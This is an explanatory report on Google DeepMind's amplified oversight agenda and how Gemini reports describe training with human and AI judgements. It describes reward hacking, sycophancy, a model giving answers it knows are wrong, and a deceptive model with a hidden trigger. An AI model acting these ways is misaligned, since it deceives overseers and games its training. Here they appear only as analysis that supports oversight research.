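# Google DeepMind's amplified oversight agenda and the training described in Gemini reports

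## How models are trained on human and AI judgements, and where Google describes it

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, and Gemini is the family of large language models that Google has released since December 2023. Training such a model has two broad phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. In post-training, the developer trains it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Much of post-training depends on people or other models judging whether an answer is good.

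The human and AI judgements used to train models become unreliable when the answer is too hard for the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper's plan for training a well-behaved model begins with "amplified oversight", the use of AI systems to help people judge outputs they could not judge well alone. Google also publishes accounts of how it builds and tests each Gemini model. To compare the plan with those accounts, a reader needs to know how judgements are used in training and what each kind of document is for.

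### From preferences to a reward

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer gathers prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers. Nobody has to compare or score answers during this training.

Most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pre-training and SFT, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning, according to an informal research update from Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team. The team took a Gemini model that had only been pre-trained and fine-tuned it on Gemini's own SFT data. The researchers had expected a different result, and they warned that the finding may not apply to other model families or future Gemini versions. So the reward, which most of this account covers, explains only part of how a Gemini model behaves.

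Next, the developer collects human preferences by paying people, called raters, to compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Their choices make up the preference data. Choosing the better answer is easier than writing a good one, and raters tend to agree more on which answer is better than on what score out of ten each deserves.

Raters cannot read every answer that a model produces during training, so the developer trains a second model to stand in for them. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. In his survey of the field, Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, describes the usual design: a language model with an extra output that produces the number, which developers train with a loss that goes back to a statistical model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry (1952). The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores, s(A)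 and s(B), into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. It equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that the rater prefers A. If the rater did choose A, the training loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, −ln(0.73), or about 0.31. If the rater had chosen B, the loss would have been −ln(0.27), or about 1.31, and training would have made a much larger correction, moving the two scores closer together. Repeating these corrections over all the comparisons produces scores that predict what raters choose.

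The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes nothing. Scores can therefore rank the answers, but they can't show whether any of them is good.

The last step is reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Wu describes several algorithms for this. One of them, GRPO, draws a group of answers to the same prompt and takes their average reward as the baseline. If four answers score 1.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, the average is 0.5, so the first answer stands 0.7 above it and becomes more probable, while the other three become less so. Developers commonly subtract a penalty as the model drifts away from its starting point, so that the quantity to maximise is

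score − β × ln(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer at the start)

on average over the model's answers. A large β keeps the model close to where it began, and a small β lets it chase the score. The whole sequence, from preference data through reward model to RL, goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). There is a shortcut, direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model and fine-tunes the language model on the preference data itself.

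### Rewards that do not come from raters

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, and some tasks don't need them. A mathematics problem may have a known answer, and a program can be run against unit tests (small automatic checks of whether code does what it should). A verifiable reward comes from such a check, without human or model judgement. Wu's examples include the rules for accuracy and format that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, and a method that trains a code-writing model on the results of unit tests as they run. Legal memos and medical advice have no equivalent of a unit test, and even in mathematics a check on the final answer can pass an argument with a mistake in the middle.

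The other substitute is a language model acting as a judge. The developer gives it a prompt and two answers, often with written instructions about what to look for, and asks which answer is better. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the developer trains a reward model on these judgements instead of human preference data, and RL proceeds as before. A developer can also skip the separate reward model and use the judge's score directly as the reward.

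RLAIF originated in Constitutional AI, a method that Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in 2022. They wrote a list of principles, the "constitution". In the first stage, the model criticised its own answers against a principle and rewrote them, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewrites. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices supplied the preference data on harmlessness. Human comparisons still supplied the data on helpfulness. Wu reports that Lee and colleagues later showed that RLAIF can perform about as well as RLHF. This result is good evidence about cost but weaker evidence about difficult questions, because such comparisons normally rely on people to decide which system's answers are better, and so work only where people can tell.

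### When the score and the answer come apart

RL reinforces whatever scores highly, even if the developer didn't intend it. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward score without doing the task better. If raters have tended to pick the longer of two answers, a reward model may overvalue length, and the model being trained will then pad its answers. Verifiable rewards can also be hacked, for example by a program that returns the outputs needed to pass the tests but fails on every other input. Wu lists reward hacking as a drawback of trained reward models, along with overfitting and the cost of preference data.

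Developers can often fix cases like these, but only because a person who reads the padded answer or the rigged program can see what is wrong with it. Developers can then use new comparisons or better tests to bring the score closer to what they wanted.

Shah and colleagues describe a case in which that fails. An AI system gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, although "the AI knows the answers are actually incorrect". A rater who cannot tell a good answer from a convincing one will prefer the convincing one, and the reward model will learn the same preference. Because the reward model has learned the rater's mistaken judgement correctly, more comparisons from equally fallible raters only train it to reproduce the error more precisely.

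Suppose that, on some type of question, raters prefer a convincing wrong answer to a correct but awkward one in 73 comparisons out of 100. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when the wrong answer scores about one point more than the correct one. Suppose also that the model initially gives the two answers equally often. Under the penalised objective, the optimal model multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by e^(1/β). With β at 1, it gives the wrong answer 73 per cent of the time, matching the raters' error rate. At 0.5 the figure is 88 per cent, and at 0.25 it is 98. Real training stops short of this optimum and the numbers are only an illustration, but in general, harder optimisation makes the model favour the wrong answer more consistently than the raters did.

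Using a language model as the judge does not by itself remove the difficulty. The judge may know things that the human rater does not, but it may also be misled by the same convincing answer, or share the blind spots of the model it is judging, particularly if both come from the same family. Someone still has to establish that its verdicts are right on questions where people cannot check them. Replacing the rater with an AI system therefore differs from using one to help the rater see what is wrong.

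### The documents

Four kinds of document bear on how Google trains and oversees Gemini, and they differ in authorship and purpose.

The April 2025 paper is a research agenda, setting out what its thirty named authors think is worth doing. They include Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and they ask readers to treat their approach as "exploratory" and expect it to change. They wrote the paper as an argument about future systems, not as a record of how Google trained any particular Gemini model.

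A technical report is the long account of a model family, credited to "Gemini Team, Google". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) compares these reports to academic papers and says they cover the models' capabilities, limitations and benchmark performance. Google publishes them rarely. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) stated a policy of one detailed report for each model family, with the next to follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. The report on that family, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June.

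Model cards are much shorter, and Google DeepMind issues them for individual models. Their stated purpose is to give essential information, including known limitations, mitigations and safety performance. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, describes them as simple, structured overviews of how a model "was designed and evaluated". Google revises the cards, sometimes more than once, so the date on a card may be that of its latest revision rather than its first publication. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind said it was providing more information than in earlier cards, hoping to help developers who build on the model. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune on 9 April 2025, reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its model card, in apparent violation of promises made to the US government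 and at international summits.

A frontier safety report applies the Frontier Safety Framework, a set of protocols for severe risks from highly capable models. Google DeepMind first released the framework in May 2024 and has revised it several times, most recently as version 3.1 in *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; cybersecurity; machine learning research; and harmful manipulation. It adds an exploratory approach to misalignment, in which a system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Safety reports give the full results of these assessments, and the model cards summarise them.

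The model card for Gemini 4 Argon is 14 pages long and the safety report is 217, according to the blogger thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. But length is a poor guide to how much a document can reveal about training. In the table of contents of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the section on model training begins on page 8 and the next section begins on page 9.

Google (2026) also completed a form-style summary of Gemini's training data. It lists broad categories, including human-preference data, but does not describe how that data is produced.

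Gemini 4 Argon is the newest main Gemini model with a model card. Google released it to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*) and revised the card the same day. It then announced Carbon on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*), and Hydrogen and Neon in November (*Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*; *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). The index of model cards has none for Carbon, and its newest entry, from 5 November, predates the Hydrogen and Neon announcements.

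In order of date, the main documents are these, with the latest revision given for model cards:

- December 2023: technical report on Gemini 1.0
- 2024: technical report on Gemini 1.5
- April 2025: the research agenda by Shah and colleagues; model card for Gemini 2.0 Flash (15 April)
- June 2025: technical report on Gemini 2.5 (17 June); model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro (27 June)
- August 2025: model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (1 August)
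- November 2025: model card for Gemini 3 Pro (18 November) and its Frontier Safety Framework report
- February 2026: Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) (19 February)
- May to September 2026: model cards for Gemini 3.5 Flash (19 May), 3.6 Flash (21 July), 3.7 Flash (13 August) and 3.8 Flash (2 September)
- October 2026: model card for Gemini 4 Argon (13 October) and its safety and security report

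## What the April 2025 paper proposes

Shah and colleagues divide the training of an aligned model into three tasks for the developer, covered in sections 6.1 to 6.3 of their paper. The first, amplified oversight, is finding a way to tell good outputs from bad ones. The second, guiding model behaviour, is training the model on those judgements. The third, robust training, is working out which inputs need judging so that the model also behaves well in situations nobody judged.

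Samuel Albanie, a co-author of the paper, summarised its approach to training in a podcast interview with Filan (2025), *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*. He described it as getting really good labels, using them to train the model, and focusing on good generalisation. Albanie worked mostly on the paper's assumptions about how AI will develop, so others probably drafted the sections on training that he was summarising.

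### From informed oversight to amplified oversight

Shah and colleagues count a model as misaligned if it produces harmful outputs for reasons its designers would not endorse, and those reasons lie in the model or its training. If an assistant jokes about death to someone at a funeral because nobody told it about the funeral, the cause lies outside the model, and the authors class the joke as a mistake. An assistant that praises a weak argument because the user likes it is a different case, since raters may have rewarded that kind of agreement during training. The model need not be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could in principle detect it in the model's internal activity.

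On this definition, overseers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the model "knew" when it produced an output and always judged correctly whether to endorse that output. The authors call this principle informed oversight. Suppose a model proposes a plan with a harmful side effect, and the overseer asks what side effects to expect. The model either answers honestly or conceals the effect, and an overseer who knew everything the model "knew" would also know about the concealment. The principle does not cover harms the model fails to foresee, such as those from a new compound with unexpectedly destructive properties.

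Amplified oversight is a less ambitious version that takes one input and one output at a time. The aim is for a person to give feedback on that pair which is as good as they could give if they

1. understood all the reasons why the AI system produced the output, and
2. had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision.

The first condition makes up for missing knowledge. *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the paper (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of Move 37 by the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Even Go experts did not see at first that the move was strong. The second condition makes up for haste, fatigue and bias, which can lead a person to decide badly even with all the facts.

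No real overseer meets either condition, so nobody can check directly whether a judgement reaches the standard. Experimenters have to imitate the gap between person and machine, either by hiding information from the judge or by using a weaker language model as the judge. Shah and colleagues see drawbacks in both. Hiding information doesn't weaken the judge's reasoning, so it doesn't imitate a future AI system that may also reason better than its overseer and be more persuasive. A weaker model may be unable to follow the arguments at all.

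Other researchers usually call amplified oversight "scalable oversight". Albanie told Filan that the authors chose a new name partly because people had used the old one for many things. Their definition covers only the quality of a single judgement, and the paper deals separately with how many such judgements a developer can afford.

The definition also leaves out one of the two sources of misalignment in the paper. Amplified oversight targets the other, specification gaming, in which the reward or the training data favour something the designers did not want. In one of the paper's examples, a share-trading system earns reward for making money and loses reward when it is caught insider trading. This rewards undetected fraud, which a better-informed judge would penalise.

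The other source is goal misgeneralisation, in which the model learns an unintended goal that fits the training data and becomes apparent only in new situations. A coding system might learn to get its changes accepted when the designers wanted it to write good code. As long as reviewers catch bad code, both goals earn much the same reward. The difference appears later, when the system has more permissions and less supervision. Even a perfect judge of the training examples cannot distinguish two goals that produce the same behaviour on all of them. The paper leaves this problem to robust training.

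The paper's main illustration of amplified oversight is a model that writes legal contracts. If a contract runs to several thousand pages, even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that it does what the client wanted, and a developer could hardly afford to label one example. A second AI system, trained to point out flaws in contracts, can pick out a few lines and explain what is wrong with them. A person then reads those lines and decides whether the flaw is real, which is easier than finding it.

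The second system helps the lawyer most when it finds a flaw. If it reports none, the contract may be sound or the system may have missed a problem, and the lawyer cannot tell which without reading the rest. The lawyer therefore needs some reason to believe that the system would have found and reported a serious flaw. Much of the paper's discussion of methods is about how to justify that belief.

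### The ladder of methods

The April 2025 paper presents its methods as a series of problems, where the technique that addresses each problem runs into a new one. The series starts with tasks that don't need amplified oversight, either because a verifiable reward is available or because the desired behaviour is so simple that examples already exist or people can easily write them.

For harder tasks, developers can pay for human demonstrations, but good ones are expensive and don't show how one answer compares with another. RLHF addresses both problems.

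RLHF fails when the rater cannot evaluate the answer. Shah and colleagues draw an analogy to the complexity classes P, the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, the problems whose solutions it can check quickly. Moving from human demonstrations to human ratings is like moving from P to NP, since the human has to check an answer instead of producing it, but some problems are too hard even to check.

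Critique is the next step, and the first in which an AI system helps the rater. A model points out possible mistakes, and the rater reads its comments before deciding. The paper cites two experiments by other groups. Saunders and colleagues (2022) collected critiques written by people, fine-tuned a language model to write its own, and found that the model's critiques helped people spot problems in texts such as summaries. McAleese and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train models to look for bugs in code written by other models, and raters caught more bugs with this help than without it. Both experiments used tasks that people could already judge to some extent.

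The critique may be wrong, and the rater may be unable to tell. The next step is debate, in which a second AI system challenges the first one's claims before a human judge, and any criticism can itself be criticized. Debate helps only if it is easier to refute a lie than to tell one that survives the debate. Shah and colleagues describe whether this is true as a major focus of current work.

Two related schemes also build hard judgements out of easier ones. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by combining answers to simpler subquestions, and the result becomes a training signal. The method relies on that person to combine the answers. In recursive reward modelling, someone has to choose useful subproblems that are simpler than the main task. The developer uses RLHF to train agents on them, and those agents then help with harder problems.

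Almost every technique above RLHF on the ladder relies on reasons that an AI system can state. Some of a model's reasons may have no short description in words, for instance when they come from statistical patterns across a very large dataset. A doctor's hunch about a patient is perhaps the closest human equivalent. Shah and colleagues say that amplified oversight should also account for such reasons, but they propose no specific method. Their two-part standard therefore requires more than any technique on the ladder is designed to deliver.

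### What raters need

Amplified oversight generally keeps people involved in training, evaluation and monitoring, so that human values determine what counts as good. The authors leave open what form this involvement should take, and expect people to delegate some judgements as their trust in the AI grows. They say that in a good partnership, the rater and the assistant should have complementary strengths, so that together they outperform either one alone.

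Giving the rater more help does not by itself achieve this. If the assistant supplies an answer with a persuasive explanation, the rater may come to accept whatever it says, which Shah and colleagues call over-reliance. As a made-up example, take a set of yes-or-no questions on which the assistant is right 80 per cent of the time. A rater who always follows it is also right 80 per cent of the time, and so adds nothing. If the rater accepts all the correct advice and rejects a quarter of the wrong advice, the figure rises to 85. But a rater who also rejects a tenth of the correct advice ends up at 77, below the assistant working alone. A developer therefore has to measure the pair against each partner separately. Shah and colleagues treat the choice of what to show the rater as a problem in human-computer interaction, a field that has long studied when people trust automated advice.

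Hybridisation avoids some of this because the human rater doesn't need to see the AI's opinion. People and AI systems can each rate every item, and the developer then combines the ratings. Alternatively, the developer can assign items to raters in advance, perhaps sending arithmetic to the model and questions of tone to people. The paper classes both hybridisation and assistance as complementarity, although hybridisation does not improve the human ratings themselves.

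The paper also aims to correct for human bias. RLHF optimises for answers that raters endorse at the time, including some that they would reject after more thought. The paper gives several possible causes for a reward model's bias towards long answers. Raters may be rewarding informative answers, which tend to be longer, and the reward model then learns to favour length. Raters may simply like long answers, or they may be tired or careless and fall back on the rule that longer is better. Better comparison data could fix the first problem, but more judgements from the same tired raters would not fix the last.

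The paper lists other biases besides length. People tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs, which may teach a model to flatter its users. The order in which a rater reads two answers can also affect the choice. One remedy is to avoid asking for judgements where bias is severe. Another is to learn a model of how people's judgements go wrong and use it to infer, from a rater's choice, what the rater would have endorsed on reflection. The paper describes this second approach as ambitious, and its summary says Google DeepMind could pursue it if bias turns out to be a problem in practice.

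### Why debate came first

Shah and colleagues plan to focus their amplified oversight work "most heavily on debate". They compare it with an alternative, weak-to-strong generalisation, which Burns and colleagues proposed in 2023. Researchers using that approach accept that human judgements will be flawed, and change the model's architecture, training objective or optimiser in the hope that a strong model will learn the right behaviour from weak supervision.

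Researchers have no good theory of which changes would produce the right kind of generalisation. If the pupil copies the teacher's errors, or learns something else entirely, it may be impossible to tell on the questions that matter. The authors say they are more hopeful about improving the judgements through debate than about understanding and controlling generalisation well enough to rely on it, because of what they currently believe about debate's theoretical properties. The theory of debate also lets them study part of the problem before superhuman systems exist, and today's language models allow some experiments.

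This is a reasoned bet, but the experiments the authors survey had mixed results. Some found that debate helped the judge, and others found little or no benefit. Debate is also harder than RLHF for both debaters and judges. The debaters have to learn by reinforcement over several turns against an opponent who is also learning. Human judges reason well but have limited patience, and language model judges may need a lot of extra training before they can weigh opposing arguments.

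Shah and colleagues argue that having the model explain each answer is not enough, because it can give convincing explanations in bad faith. In a well-designed debate, another system has an incentive to expose such explanations, and honesty should be the winning strategy. A proof about ideal players does not establish whether training will find that strategy.

As next steps, the paper proposes experiments in which language models debate difficult coding problems or the factual accuracy of information, with human experts as judges. It calls for tasks on which AI systems could outperform people, because researchers can't see what debate adds on a task that RLHF already handles well. But if the task is too hard for current systems, training won't get started.

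### Cheaper judges below amplified oversight

Even if amplified oversight works, a developer cannot use it on every answer. Albanie told Filan that it is likely to be "extraordinarily expensive", and that the second job, guiding model behaviour, aims to get as much as possible out of it. Shah and colleagues express the constraint as a fixed supervision budget. Money for human raters, computing power for models that rate answers, and the quality of the available feedback are all limited.

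The simplest response is to build a system that "can cheaply approximate the expensive oversight signal" and use it widely. The paper says the developer can train a reward model, as in RLHF, or prompt a language model to do the judging, as in Constitutional AI. It presents both as ordinary parts of the plan, so a Gemini report that describes a model as the judge during training is compatible with the agenda, even if no person sees the answers that the model scores.

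A reward model can be compatible with the proposal without bringing amplified oversight into training. It is a low-compute judge meant to approximate something better than itself, so its contribution to oversight depends on what it approximates. For example, two reward models could have the same design, but one learns from raters who compared answers unaided and the other from raters who first read a debate about each pair. Only the second brings any amplified oversight into training, but a short technical report could describe both as reward models trained on human preference data. A reader would need to know how the raters worked to tell them apart.

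The same technique can also serve more than one purpose. Constitutional AI appears in section 6.1 as a form of critique and in section 6.2 as an inexpensive source of judgements. When Filan asked where it belonged, Albanie said that turning a constitution into behaviour was roughly what the paper meant by guiding the model, while a constitution with gaps would call for something closer to robust training. He also accepted Filan's objection that the two blend into each other. Whether a method in a Gemini report matches the agenda therefore depends more on its function there than on its name.

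Section 6.2 of the paper also discusses ways to get more information from each judgement. A comparison between two answers carries at most one bit of information, or slightly more if the rater can declare a draw, however long the rater thought about it. Written corrections or comments would carry more. In a long task, the developer can ask for feedback on every step as well as on the result, which helps locate the model's errors. If a proof fails at step twelve of twenty, a single low score at the end doesn't show which step was wrong.

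In section 6.3, Shah and colleagues set out what a judge that uses few resources needs to be trustworthy. They expect it to be less accurate than more resource-intensive oversight, and typically weaker than the model it judges. To get an aligned judge, they suggest bootstrapping, in which the previous generation of AI judges the new one. An aligned judge should do its best at the task, and the developer has already worked to align it. The argument assumes that this earlier work succeeded. If the old model has a blind spot, its successor may inherit it, and since the successor is more capable, the judge is less able to assess the hardest answers.

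A judge that is cheap to run should know when it might be wrong and ask for help. The authors treat this as the difference between such a judge and amplified oversight, which has to give a verdict on every case it receives. To ask at the right moments, the judge needs calibrated confidence, which means that about nine in ten of the verdicts it gives with 90 per cent confidence should be right.

The paper notes that a model becomes calibrated without extra work when a developer trains it directly on the target data with a suitable loss. The Bradley-Terry loss used for reward models is suitable, but it trains them to predict raters' choices. A reward model can therefore be well calibrated and still repeat raters' mistakes, and its confidence would give no reason to refer those cases for review. For this reason, the paper calls for confidence that is calibrated against the most reliable oversight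 available. This is harder for language models prompted to act as judges, because they report their own uncertainty inconsistently. Researchers have had promising results from teaching a model to state its confidence in words, checking whether its answers keep their meaning when the input changes slightly, and reading its internal activity.

How well referral works depends on whether the cheap judge is less confident about the answers it gets wrong, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there are 100,000 answers to judge, the cheap judge costs $1 per answer, and full oversight costs $1,000 per answer and is always right. Full oversight of everything would cost $100 million. If the cheap judge takes every answer and refers 1 per cent for full oversight, the total is $1.1 million. Now suppose the cheap judge gets 500 answers wrong. If all 500 are among the 1,000 it refers, the final judgements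 contain no errors. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, referral catches about five of the errors, and the model trains on the other 495. The cost is the same in both cases, so an outsider can't tell how well a referral system works from its cost or from the fact that it exists.

### Finding the inputs that need judging

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" argues that a limited amount of good oversight is probably enough to prevent harm in the average case, but may not prevent rare failures. A model may behave well on everything that resembles its training but badly in an unusual context the developer never thought to include, or it may behave differently once it sees strong evidence that it is in real use.

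Robust training tries to include such cases in the training data. The developer searches for inputs on which the model fails, has a judge evaluate the model's answers to them, and trains the model to do better. Simple search methods include making small changes to existing inputs and prompting a language model to write difficult ones. In adversarial search, people or automated systems deliberately look for the inputs that cause the most damage. In active learning, the judge concentrates on inputs where the model is uncertain or where a failure would matter most.

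Shah and colleagues doubt that this process always ends with a robust model, since it may fix only the kind of failure that is easiest to find. In an extreme case, a deceptive model could misbehave only when its input contains the factors of some enormous number. The model could check the factors quickly, but the developer could never compute them, so no search over ordinary inputs would find the trigger. One proposal is to search over the model's internal states instead and create the state that the factors would produce. But this search might create a state in which the model believes that the developer wants the bad action.

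A weaker judge is most likely to be wrong on new inputs, and training rewards the model for any bad output the judge approves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* therefore calls for judges that either generalise well to unfamiliar inputs or refer them to a stronger source.

The paper also proposes that, as a general rule, developers test the finished model with techniques that were not used to train it. If bad behaviour disappears after training against a judge, the model may have become aligned, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways the judge cannot detect. Running the same judge again cannot distinguish these outcomes. If researchers plan to examine a model's internal activity after training, for example, it may be wise not to give the judge that tool during training.

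### How firm the plan is

The paper presents its agenda as exploratory, calls many of its techniques nascent, and leaves open whether informed oversight will work in practice. It allows for optimistic outcomes, in which methods like RLHF are largely sufficient, and pessimistic ones, in which nobody can effectively oversee a superhuman system. Sections 6.1 to 6.3 name no Gemini model that is to use any of these methods and set no deadline.

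Other parts of the paper give outsiders more reason to look for the methods in practice. The paper treats the arrival of powerful AI by 2030 as plausible, so it proposes an "anytime" approach, one that a developer could put into effect quickly if necessary. It therefore concentrates on measures that fit easily into the current training pipeline, as critiques for raters, combined ratings and judges that escalate uncertain cases all would. According to the paper, if researchers can show that amplified oversight helps on real tasks, it could spread and significantly affect how developers build and deploy advanced systems "within the next few years".

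Dragan and colleagues are less careful about tense in the public announcement, where they write that "we enlist the AI systems themselves to help us provide feedback" and give debate as the example. A reader could take this as an account of how Google already trains its models. They also describe amplified oversight as being able to tell whether an AI's answers are good, which would also fit ordinary RLHF on easy questions. But they introduce the paper as a "starting point" for discussion, and the full paper is a better guide to what the team was promising. The firmest statement about future work in the paper's account of amplified oversight is the plan to concentrate on debate, which is a commitment about research, not about Gemini.

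### Aims to check against a training report

The following aims, from sections 6.1 to 6.3 of the paper, are worded so that a reader could look for them in a developer's account of training a model.

1. Raters see AI-produced help, such as critiques, before they judge an answer.
2. The developer measures whether raters and their AI assistant do better together than either does alone, and whether raters follow the assistant when it is wrong.
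3. Human and AI ratings both contribute to the training signal, either because the developer combines them or because a stated rule decides which of the two rates each item.
4. The developer looks for biases in human ratings, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, and corrects for them.
5. Two AI systems debate an answer before a judge, and the outcome feeds into training.
6. A reward model or a prompted language model stands in for a more expensive source of judgements, and the report identifies that source. The stand-in may be a model from the previous generation.
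7. Model judges estimate their own uncertainty and refer doubtful cases to a stronger model or a person.
8. The developer searches for inputs on which the model fails, including by adversarial means, and trains on them.
9. The tests of the finished model's alignment use different techniques from those that supplied the training signal.

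## Gemini 1.0 and 1.5: human preferences and a reward model

Google published its first account of how it trains Gemini in December 2023, sixteen months before the April 2025 paper. The 2023 account describes a conventional RLHF pipeline in which other models wrote, revised and selected some of the training data.

The Gemini 1.0 report has two versions. The original covers post-training in a few paragraphs about reducing harm. After renaming its Bard chatbot Gemini, Google rewrote the report and gave post-training its own section.

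### Four stages

The revised version of *Gemini* (2023), credited to Google's Gemini Team, describes four stages. The team first collected prompts meant to represent real use, including multi-turn conversations. These came from vendors, licensed third-party sources and "synthetic approaches". The team used the same prompts as the basis for example answers and raters' feedback, and again during reinforcement learning.

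The second stage was supervised fine-tuning. Human experts wrote some of the target answers, and a model generated the others. A person revised or reviewed the model's answers "in some cases", so some went into training without individual human review. For instructions a program could check, such as a word limit, the team generated answers and edited them to make sure they complied.

In the third stage, raters compared candidate answers to the same prompt and gave feedback on single answers, judging qualities such as creativity, safety and factuality. The team found that the value of this feedback depended greatly on which prompts it chose and how it sampled the candidate answers. This is plausible, since a reward model learns very little from a choice between two nearly identical answers. The team then trained reward models to match human preferences "as closely as possible". This is a lower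 standard than the April 2025 paper sets for amplified oversight.

The fourth stage, reinforcement learning, ran in a loop with the third. As the model improves, it writes answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, which makes the reward model's scores less reliable. The team therefore kept evaluating the reward model and collecting new data to improve it.

In one test on prompts about images, raters preferred a Gemini Pro model trained with both SFT and RLHF to one trained with SFT alone, by 0.223 ± 0.06 on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. But RLHF optimises for raters' preferences, so this result is weak evidence about whether the preferred answers were correct.

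### Several scores in one reward

The original version of *Gemini* gives a detail about the reward model that Google left out of the rewritten sections on post-training and safety. It describes a "multi-headed reward model", a network with several outputs, and a weighted sum of scores for helpfulness, factuality and safety. The most natural reading is that the reward had the form

reward = a × helpfulness + b × factuality + c × safety

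where a, b and c are weights chosen by the developer. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A helpful but careless answer that scores 2.0, 0.5 and 0.5 earns a reward of 1.25, and so does a more cautious one that scores 1.0, 1.5 and 1.5. If the developer changes the weights to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the careless answer drops to 0.95 and the cautious one rises to 1.35. These numbers are invented, and Google did not publish its own weights. They determine how much helpfulness the model should give up for safety, a decision that no individual rater makes.

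The team also found it critical to balance safety refusals with helpful answers in the reward model's training data, because otherwise the model might learn that refusing is good in general. The rewritten report refers to reward models in the plural and does not mention separate heads or a weighted sum. Google may have changed the design or only the description.

### Safety training with written policies

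For safety, the team concentrated on "harm-inducing queries", the small share of prompts to which an unprotected model would probably respond harmfully. It listed about 20 types of harm, including hate speech and ungrounded medical advice. Policy experts and engineers wrote queries based on failures they had seen, and language models generated more from policy instructions and keywords. The rest came from automated red teaming, in which software searches for prompts that make the model misbehave. Google was therefore already searching for inputs that made the model fail and training on them, a practice the April 2025 paper classes as robust training.

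The team collected some good answers to these queries from people and generated others with a recipe "loosely inspired" by Anthropic's Constitutional AI. The team gave a language model passages, which it called "constitutions", based on Google's content policies, and had the model revise answers and choose between candidates. The passage depended on the type of query. For questions about elections, for example, the team used one that favoured a neutral point of view.

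The recipe used an AI system's judgement in Gemini's training as early as 2023, but to select example answers. Google described the recipe under supervised fine-tuning, so when a model chose between two candidate answers, Gemini was trained to imitate the chosen one. In Anthropic's method, such choices are used to train a reward model instead. The original version of *Gemini* reports that the recipe dealt with most of the text harms the team had identified in Gemini Pro, with no noticeable loss of helpfulness, but gives no figures for either claim.

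RLHF was again the next step. The team chose queries and answers based on observed failures and its safety policies, collected preferences about them, and added those preferences to the reward model's training data. It listed these preferences under human feedback but did not specify who gave them.

The team found that text-only safety training examples were ineffective against harmful queries that combined text with images, so it had to build separate examples for those queries.

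### The raters and what they saw

The original version says that Google ensured the people who created and labelled data all received at least a local living wage, while the revised version says that Google's contracts require vendors to pay it. Neither passage gives an amount.

The revised report says human experts wrote some of the example answers, but it calls the people who compared answers simply "human raters". For some data projects, the team considered diversity of age, gender presentation, race and ethnicity. Raters who assessed harmful images in safety tests had specialised training, a daily limit on that work and access to wellbeing support.

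*Gemini* gives more specific numbers for translation checks and product testing than for preference data. At least three people rated each machine-translated training example, and the team kept it if a majority found the translation accurate. If each of three raters is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, but a majority vote does not correct a misunderstanding they all share. For Gemini Advanced, Google's paid chatbot at the time, 164 Google employees took part in red teaming, and safety evaluations produced more than 100,000 ratings. The post-training section does not give the number of preference raters, how many comparisons they made or how often they agreed.

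Other developers also disclosed little about this work. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that all the companies in the index's first edition, in 2023, were opaque about data labour. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2024) scored 14 developers on 100 indicators, including whether they disclose the wages they pay for data labour. Developers had released much new information by then, but most or all of them remained opaque about data labour.

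The Gemini 1.0 report's sections on post-training and safety mitigations don't mention AI help for raters. A caption refers to "human-AI feedback", but the accompanying text describes feedback from people.

The team came closest to helping raters judge in a test of how well the models followed complicated prompts. Raters received an answer together with a list of the separate instructions in the prompt, sometimes dozens of them, and marked whether the answer followed each one. Gemini Advanced followed 87.4 per cent of the instructions, but every instruction in only 54.1 per cent of the prompts. Such a list makes a requirement harder to overlook, but it does not help a rater who cannot tell whether the requirement has been met. The report does not say whether people or a model compiled the lists. The ratings measured finished models and are not described as training data.

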